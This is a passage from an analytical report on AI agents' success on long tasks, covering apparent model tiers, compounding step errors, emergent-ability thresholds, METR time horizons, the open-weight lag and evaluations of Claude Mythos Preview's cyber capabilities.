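| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.48 (1.46–5.26) | 2.82 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 (1.59–4.16) | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 (1.07–1.54) | 1.26 |
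| Mistral 24B | 63.0% | 59.9% | 1.02 (0.87–1.20) | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 0.98 (0.90–1.08) | 1.01 |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.71 (0.56–0.86) | 0.84 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.42 (0.30–0.57) | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 (0.15–0.41) | 0.31 |

The pass rates alone reproduce the split, though they fit less well for the three weakest models. The reported factors for those models are 15% to 23% lower than the pass rates predict, perhaps because the ICC differed between shorter and longer tasks. Still, the factor provides no evidence of a top tier beyond what the pass rates already showed.

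The jump from 1.26 for Qwen3 32B to 2.37 for GLM-4.5 Air is large because the data include no model between them. A model with success rates halfway between theirs, about 82% on shorter tasks and 61% on longer ones, would have a factor of 1.6. The jump is also less unusual as a ratio. GLM-4.5 Air's factor is 1.9 times Qwen3 32B's, while Qwen3 30B's is 1.7 times Mistral Nemo's, and nobody has proposed a tier boundary between Mistral Nemo and Qwen3 30B.

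Three of the top four models have confidence intervals that overlap with Qwen3 32B's, although Khanal and colleagues state that none of the four overlap with those of the other six. The factors probably still differ, since a direct comparison can find a difference even when intervals overlap slightly, but a difference between two neighbors on a list isn't enough to make a tier boundary.

The measure's name is also misleading. Most of the variance here is between tasks, but the researchers interpret a high factor as a sign that results vary more from run to run on long tasks. An agent that solved the same 83% of the longer tasks in every run would have a high factor but no run-to-run variation.

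Their advice to prefer models with both a high factor and a high success rate on long tasks could therefore backfire. If MiniMax M2.5 improved from 83% to 94% on the longer tasks, its factor would fall from 2.60 to about 1, and an agent that solved every long task would have a factor of zero.

### Faster decay and "meltdowns"

If weak models' success rates fell faster with task length than a constant error rate per step predicts, longer tasks would widen the gap between the groups. Khanal and colleagues report such faster-than-geometric decay. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. They assume that long tasks have four times as many steps, so a constant error rate predicts success on 0.758⁴, or 33%, of long tasks, but the model completed only 22%.

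Most of the other models do not follow this pattern. Under the same assumption, eight of the ten did better on long tasks than the geometric prediction. The result also depends heavily on the assumed ratio, since eight of the ten would have done worse than predicted if long tasks had 2.5 times as many steps.

The right length ratio probably differs by domain. In the paper's examples, a short software task takes 4–6 steps and a long one takes 15–25, which fits a factor of four, but document tasks grow only from 3–5 steps to 4–8. Six models also did better on very long tasks than on long ones, which cannot happen with a constant error rate if the very long tasks really need more steps. The groups evidently differ in more than length, so they are a poor test of how fast success rates fall as tasks get longer.

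The study also reports that the best models "melt down" most often. DeepSeek V3 did so in 19% of very long runs and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control. They detect meltdowns by measuring the entropy of tool use over a window of five calls. Entropy is zero when every call uses the same tool and rises as the calls spread over more tools. A run counts as a meltdown when the entropy passes 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier.

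Five calls spread over three tools have an entropy of at most 1.52 bits, while four tools give 1.92. The detector therefore responds when an agent uses four different tools in quick succession, which could just be searching the web, opening a page, reading a file and writing an answer. It cannot detect an agent stuck repeating one call, because that has an entropy of zero. The researchers leave to future work a check of the detector against hand-labelled meltdowns.

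Until then, the result is weaker evidence that some models' behavior breaks down than that they use more varied tools. It also doesn't match the proposed tiers, since the rates were 4% for Kimi K2.5 and 0% for GLM-4.5 Air.

### Why one benchmark can make models look grouped

Success rates cluster near 0% and 100%, so models with evenly spaced capabilities can look like tiers. On METR's logistic curve, doubling the time horizon adds 14 points to a success rate of 50% but only 4 points to one of 90%. So if each model on a list had twice the time horizon of the one before, the best few would look like a group despite the equal steps between them. The clustering is stronger on tasks where success falls more steeply with length.

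This also means the apparent boundary should move when the tasks get longer, as it does in Mittal's experiment with hidden chains of nodes. At four steps, four of the nine models succeeded at least 93% of the time, three between 47% and 73%, and two at most 7%. Mittal describes the models as falling into "two rough bands", but the scores look more like a spread.

GPT-4o-mini was in the upper group, with a perfect score at four steps. At eight steps it scored 20%, while Llama-3.3-70B, which it had outscored at four steps, scored 67%. At 16 steps, Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smallest models, had the highest score, 33%. With about 15 runs per score, some of these changes in ranking are due to chance, but real tiers should be more stable than this.

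### More models, smaller gaps

General capability indices cover far more models. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, roughly 140 models score between 115 and 159. The widest gap between neighboring scores is 1.8 points, about what one would expect if the scores were spread randomly over that range.

The models in Khanal and colleagues' study are far apart on this scale, but more than 20 other open-weight models score between Llama 3.3 70B, at 128, and MiniMax M2.5, at 147. If these models were tested too, their success rates would probably also fall in between.

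The three models in the proposed frontier cluster had nearly equal success on Khanal and colleagues' tasks, but their general capability may be very unequal. Epoch AI scores the original release of DeepSeek V3 at 133 and the March 2025 update at 137, compared with 147 and 148 for the other two models. Both versions score closer to Llama 3.3 70B than to Kimi K2.5. However, Khanal and colleagues list the model only as DeepSeek V3, so they may have used a later release with a higher score.

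The index is limited evidence for a continuum. Most of its uncertainty intervals are 6 to 11 points wide, so errors could hide a narrow gap in scores, though probably not one of 15 or 20 points. The index also combines many kinds of benchmark, so success on long tasks could still jump at some score even if the scores themselves are spread smoothly.

METR's time horizons measure long tasks more directly, but for fewer models. The table puts them next to Epoch AI's scores.

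| | Capabilities Index | 50% horizon, METR's original suite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 142.0 | 59 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 142.6 | 75 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.4 | 86 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 147.4 | 109 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 147.2 | 122 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 138 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 289 minutes |

Each horizon is at most 1.3 times the one above it, except the last, which is double. The last two models have nearly the same score on the index, so the gap does not appear on a second measure. The gap in horizons may not be real either, because METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was so uncertain. METR's list is also a selection, since METR skips some releases.

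The best candidate for a boundary between tiers is the one between reasoning models and the rest. In Sinha and colleagues' addition task, DeepSeek-R1 did far better than DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning, although the two are only 7 points apart on Epoch AI's index, with several models between them. Developers have also made the amount of reasoning adjustable. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with budgets from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Testing one model at each setting would show whether performance on the addition task jumps at some point or rises gradually with more reasoning.

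### Open-weight and closed models

People also commonly divide models into closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers, and open-weight ones. Epoch AI found that the best closed models led by an average of 8 points on its index from January to May 2026, and estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind.

The four-month figure is somewhat generous to open-weight models. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open-weight model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. Epoch AI's data on frontier models also suggests a longer lag. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

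Measures closer to agent work give similar or slightly longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months on its index of cybersecurity skills in October 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in spring 2026. METR found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 had about the same time horizons as frontier models from late 2024. These estimates cover different models and dates, so they don't establish that open-weight models lag further behind on long tasks than on short ones.

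Older and smaller closed models perform between the leading closed and open-weight models, although a lag of several months can make those two groups look like separate tiers in a table of success rates. At the pace of METR's November update, a seven-month lag corresponds to a nearly fourfold difference in time horizon. With a typical logistic slope, the open-weight model would succeed on about 58% of tasks of a length at which the closed model succeeds on 80%. The lag also changes over time. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, which include many of the leading open-weight ones, have trailed the US frontier by 4 to 14 months since 2023.

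The order of models also depends on who chose the benchmarks. Moonshot AI published scores on 35 benchmarks for its open-weight Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). In government tests of hacking tasks, however, Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent frontier models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

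Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, shows a similar split. CAISI found it weaker than Claude Opus 4 at agentic cybersecurity and software tasks, although it scores 2 points higher on Epoch AI's index. That difference is within the index's margin of error, but Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for public ones. Public scores may therefore understate how far open-weight models lag on work that nobody has trained for.

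Even a large lag on long cybersecurity tasks would not show that open-weight models are especially weak at long tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out that when an agent stalls partway through such a task, researchers cannot tell from the record of the run whether the agent lacked the hacking skill for one step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Testing the agent on that step alone would help distinguish the two.

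## Is there a threshold at which long tasks suddenly become possible?

There is little evidence that long tasks in general suddenly become possible at a certain level of capability, though success on a particular long task can rise quickly. People use "threshold" to mean a jump in a model's underlying ability, a steep rise in a pass-or-fail score while ability improves smoothly, or the success rate at which somebody is willing to rely on an agent, which depends on the job as much as on the agent.

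### Steep scores from smooth progress

If an agent has to get all 200 steps of a task right, its success rate is s^200. The table compares this task with a shorter and a longer one.

| Per-step success | 10 steps | 200 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 2% | 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 13% | 0% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 82% | 14% |

Per-step success rises by less than two percentage points from top to bottom, but success on the 200-step task rises from 2% to 82%. The apparent threshold moves when the task length changes, whereas a real jump in ability should appear between the same two agents at different lengths. On 10 steps the same agents seem to improve gradually, and on 2,000 steps even the best one usually fails. Someone who tested only the weakest and strongest agents on the 200-step task might still conclude that long tasks had suddenly become possible.

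Per-step success is also a misleading scale, because going from 98% to 99.9% cuts errors by a factor of 20. If the error rate instead halves at a steady pace, success on the 200-step task rises from 2% to 13%, 37%, 61% and 78%. Halving a small error rate raises a success rate of P to about √P, a gain of at most about 25 percentage points however long the task is. A longer task needs more halvings before its success rate starts to rise quickly, but the rise is no steeper.

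Halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can complete with a 50% success rate. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, as time horizons do in Kinniment and colleagues' November update, the success rate on a given task rises from 2% to 82% in about 16 months. That is fast, but a company that tested a new model every few months would see the rate rising.

The task length at which success falls to half is 3 steps at 80% step accuracy, 7 at 90%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%, with no special change at 80%. Sinha and colleagues write that small gains in step accuracy greatly lengthen the tasks a model can do "after a certain (high) threshold", and point to sharp growth beyond 80%. But where the curve seems to bend depends on the chart's range, and on a chart that went up to 700 steps, the bend would appear to be near 99%.

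### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers debated a similar question about language models before agents were common. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a test of short sums, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, then did much better. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ operations for the same rise, so the threshold differed between the two model families.

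Another example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that its design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change in design.

Wei and colleagues recognized that all-or-nothing scoring could make gradual gains look sudden. On six of the tasks, even among models too small to beat chance, larger models assigned higher probability to the right answer. They considered scoring an incomplete explanation, partly because some of the jumps occurred on multiple-choice questions, where errors can't build up over a long answer.

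Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps may come from the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument that accuracy and exact-match scores jump while the probability of each correct token improves smoothly and predictably. For example, on a five-token answer, a model that gets each token right 50% of the time gets the whole answer right 3% of the time, while one that gets each token right 90% of the time gets the whole answer right 59% of the time.

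In reply, Du and colleagues compared models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024). They then rescored two multiple-choice exams with smooth metrics, including the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain value.

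This is good evidence that not every threshold is an artifact of the metric. But it shows a point where improvement begins, not a sudden jump from failure to mastery, and it comes from exam questions rather than long tasks.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) surveys the dispute, including whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on a binary metric but rises continuously on a finer one. For long tasks, the answer depends on what the measurement is for. The steep rise is real to a customer who needs finished work, because they care about the pass rate. A forecaster should prefer the finer measure, because it starts to move while the pass rate is still close to zero.

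### Counting the steps

It is easier to check whether a sudden jump in success is real on long tasks than on exam questions, because a grader can count how far each run got. The UK's AISI does this with simulated computer networks that an agent has to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps.

The most informative results are for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April 2026 to help them secure their software. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, a law firm's account of the tests, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. Measured by pass rate alone, AI performance rose from 0% to 30% with one model.

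Over all ten attempts, however, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps. The three complete runs account for 96 of the 220 steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18. The next table shows how often an agent would finish at different average step counts if every step were equally hard and the first failure ended the run.

| Average steps completed, out of 32 | Runs that finish |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6% |
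| 16 | 22% |
| 22 | 46% |
| 28 | 77% |

The gap between three successes in ten and 46% could easily be due to chance. The full completions are therefore about what one would expect from an agent of intermediate capability if success rates rise gradually with capability.

The step count also rose a lot from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "continued improvement" on short hacking challenges but "significant improvement" on multi-step attacks. Compounding would produce that contrast, because a modest gain in the success rate on each step makes a large difference to the chance of completing all 32. The networks were small and weakly defended, with nobody actively protecting them, so the pass rate would probably be lower on a real network.

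A score of 0% is hard to interpret without a count of the steps the model completed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists results on CyScenarioBench, which counts only complete attacks. Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored 0%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6% and Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. The two models that scored 0% may have failed at the start or one step from the end.

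An average step count can also obscure where individual runs stopped. If every run stops at the same step, the agent probably lacks one skill, and a model that acquires it could suddenly finish the whole task. If runs stop at many different steps, accumulated errors are the more likely cause, and improvement should be gradual. Benchmark designers could distinguish these cases by publishing where each run stopped as well as the average.

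### What could cause a real jump?

Learning to detect and undo errors is one candidate for such a threshold. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps. If it repairs none of them, it completes 69-step tasks half the time. If it repairs 90%, the task length it can complete half the time rises to 693 steps, and if it repairs 99%, to 6,931. An agent that recovers from every error has no finite time horizon, because its success rate never falls to 50%, however long the task.

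METR's note on the limits of time horizons draws on this idea. It says there is a good argument that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon, so horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially. But horizons need not approach infinity suddenly. Each tenfold increase in the example requires the agent to miss a tenth as many errors as before, and each improvement could take as long as the last. The note adds that in one forecasting model, changing the assumed acceleration moves the predicted date of the first AI able to automate coding between 2028 and 2050.

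A sharper threshold appears if repairs can introduce new errors. Suppose the agent notices every error, each repair takes 20 steps, and those steps are as error-prone as any others. At an error rate of 4% per step, each repair causes 0.8 new errors on average, so the agent eventually catches up. At 6%, each repair causes 1.2, and errors usually accumulate faster than the agent can fix them.

| Errors per step | New errors per repair | Average steps to finish a 200-step task |
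|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 250 |
| 2% | 0.4 | 333 |
| 4% | 0.8 | 1,000 |
| 6% | 1.2 | Usually never finishes |

With unlimited time, the agent in the third row always finishes and the one in the last row finishes about 2% of the time. This threshold stays at a 5% error rate however long the task is, unlike the steep curve of s^200.

Real agents don't notice every error, which probably keeps them from behaving this way. Agents in the web study recovered from only a third of their errors, and those on *DMAIC-Bench* usually carried on when they should have stopped. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps and misses a tenth of them, its success rate falls to half by about 693 steps, even if it repairs every error it notices. Recovery has improved between model generations, but METR still measures finite time horizons for the best public models.

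A token budget creates a simpler kind of threshold, a real jump in success that comes from the test's settings. In the earlier example of a task that needs 200 tool calls, an agent with 99.9% per-step success would never finish with a limit of 2 million tokens, but would finish 82% of the time if the limit were raised to 3 million.

A larger token budget helps only agents that can use it. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4o stopped making progress on AISI's networks far short of its limit of 10 million tokens, while Mythos Preview's results come from runs of 100 million tokens. Flare's *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity* quotes AISI as accepting that its token cap understates what models can do. However, the cap keeps time horizons measurable and lets AISI compare models.

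Letting a model write down intermediate results is probably the best candidate for causing a real jump in success rates. Wei and colleagues suggested that a problem with many sequential steps might need a neural network with at least as many layers. A model that writes out its working can avoid this limit by using each result as an input to the next calculation. That fits the large gap between DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning version in the addition experiment, although the two also differ in training. Asking a model to write out its reasoning once seemed to have a threshold too. In the results Wei and colleagues collected, it helped with maths problems only in models with more than roughly 100 billion parameters.

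### Has the trend ever broken?

Progress sped up around 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, as we would expect if reasoning caused a jump. Time horizons doubled about every seven months over the whole period since 2019, but about every three months for models released since 2024.

Epoch AI tested for a break in the trend by fitting eight kinds of curve to early results and checking how well each predicted later ones. On three of its four capability measures, including METR's time horizon, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

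The fourth measure, an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no break. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the work developers have recently trained models to do. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect.

It is less clear whether the change was sudden. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and developers were also increasing reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers) and the computing power models use to answer. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches a similar conclusion about METR's newer results. Steady exponential growth and accelerating growth fit them equally well, but steady growth reaches a horizon of 125 years of human work in mid-2032, while accelerating growth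 reaches it at the end of 2029. The post also fits a curve that becomes infinite on a finite date, but the data contain almost no information about when that date would be.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January revision, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. The November doubling time of 3.6 months does not yet show a return to the old pace. A commenter on the post observed that the 80% horizons stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly with reasoning models, and went back to their earlier slope after o3. The 50% horizons did not slow in this way. METR derives both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so the difference may reflect the shape of the curve more than a change in reliability.

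A time horizon can also jump without a jump in ability. In their reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian point out that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. This probably doesn't explain the speed-up in METR's published trend. METR fits a curve that assumes difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of task length, which smooths over the range where difficulty barely changes, and the resulting horizons closely match Nguyen and Fithian's direct estimates of ability.

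But the longest tasks in METR's suite in that analysis take about 30 hours, and difficulty could level off again beyond that length. If month-long tasks turned out to be little harder for AI than day-long ones, a modest gain in ability would make many long tasks possible at once.

A single release is weaker evidence of a break in the trend. Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about 12 hours, up from 5. At one doubling every 89 days, the horizon would have grown to 9 hours in that time, which is well within the confidence interval for Opus 4.6.

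### The jump in Mythos's hacking ability

Mythos Preview is a better example of a model ahead of its trend. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13 months) of the linear trend that models had followed since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, which is turning a known software weakness into a working attack. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain Mythos Preview's whole lead, because two of the benchmarks on which it improved most give partial credit. These are AISI's networks and ExploitBench, which gives points for each of 16 capabilities an attacker could gain.

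A seven-month lead is large, but probably not enough to make impossible tasks routine. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports a UK government estimate that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months, compared with eight months previously. If the estimate refers to something like a time horizon, seven months of progress multiplies the horizon by 3.4. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, that would raise the success rate on a task from 20% to 40%.

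Mythos Preview's lead also depends partly on which versions people compare. An early version performed about as well as GPT-5.5, and the April version was much stronger. Training evidently produced intermediate models that nobody outside Anthropic saw, so progress looks more abrupt in the public record than it was.

Whether a model's general capability appears to jump also depends on which trend line it is compared with. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz reports Ramez Naam's calculation that Mythos broke the trend for Anthropic's models but not the trend across all companies, because Anthropic had been behind OpenAI and was now narrowly ahead. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes that this comparison is meaningful.

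There may have been another break since October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the basis for this estimate.

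In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the published points and found that a one-off jump with Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits them quite well. METR's assessment counts against a jump alone, but a jump combined with faster growth is harder to rule out with so few models.

### When is a success rate good enough?

Somebody deciding whether to use an agent needs to know what success rate the job requires. If checking the result is easy, the rate can be low. Let H be the cost of having a person do the task, A the cost of running the agent and C the cost of checking its work. Trying the agent first, and having the person do the task if it fails, costs A + C + (1 − p)H on average. This is cheaper than using the person alone when

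p > (A + C) / H

If a task takes a person 8 hours to do and an hour to check, and running the agent costs as much as half an hour of that person's time, the agent is worth using at a 19% success rate. If checking takes as long as doing the work, the agent isn't worth using at any success rate.

According to METR's note, tasks that are hard to check and have serious consequences if they go wrong can need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating. If nobody checks the work and a failure costs L, the agent is worth using when A + (1 − p)L is less than H, where A is the agent's cost, p is its success rate and H is the cost of a person doing the work. If the agent is nearly free and a failure costs 50 times as much as the person's work, the required rate is 98%. This assumes that the person never fails, so the required rate would be lower in practice.

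An agent can take years to get from one of these bars to the other. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, going from 19% to 98% on the same task takes nearly ten doublings of the time horizon, or almost three years at the pace of the November update. Two companies with these different bars could therefore start giving agents the same kind of 8-hour task almost three years apart, and each might say that agents started to work when it made that decision.

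The required success rate also limits how long a task one can delegate. Flare puts Claude Mythos's time horizon at 16 hours for 50% success and 3 hours for 80%. Extending the same curve to 98% gives about 9 minutes, but this is only a rough guide because METR's data are sparse at high success rates. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives reliability as one reason why a long headline horizon doesn't mean that AI can take over every shorter task.

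METR adds that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work people can automate. Even if an agent needs human help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

Wiblin points out in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that steady gains in ability can still produce huge jumps in practical impact. The number of serious software vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Mythos Preview's release.

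Epoch AI doubts that Mythos Preview had become that much better at finding vulnerabilities, since earlier models were already good at it and Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search. Its clearest advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which vulnerabilities were serious. That reduces C, the cost of checking, so an agent can become worth using even if it finds no more vulnerabilities than before.
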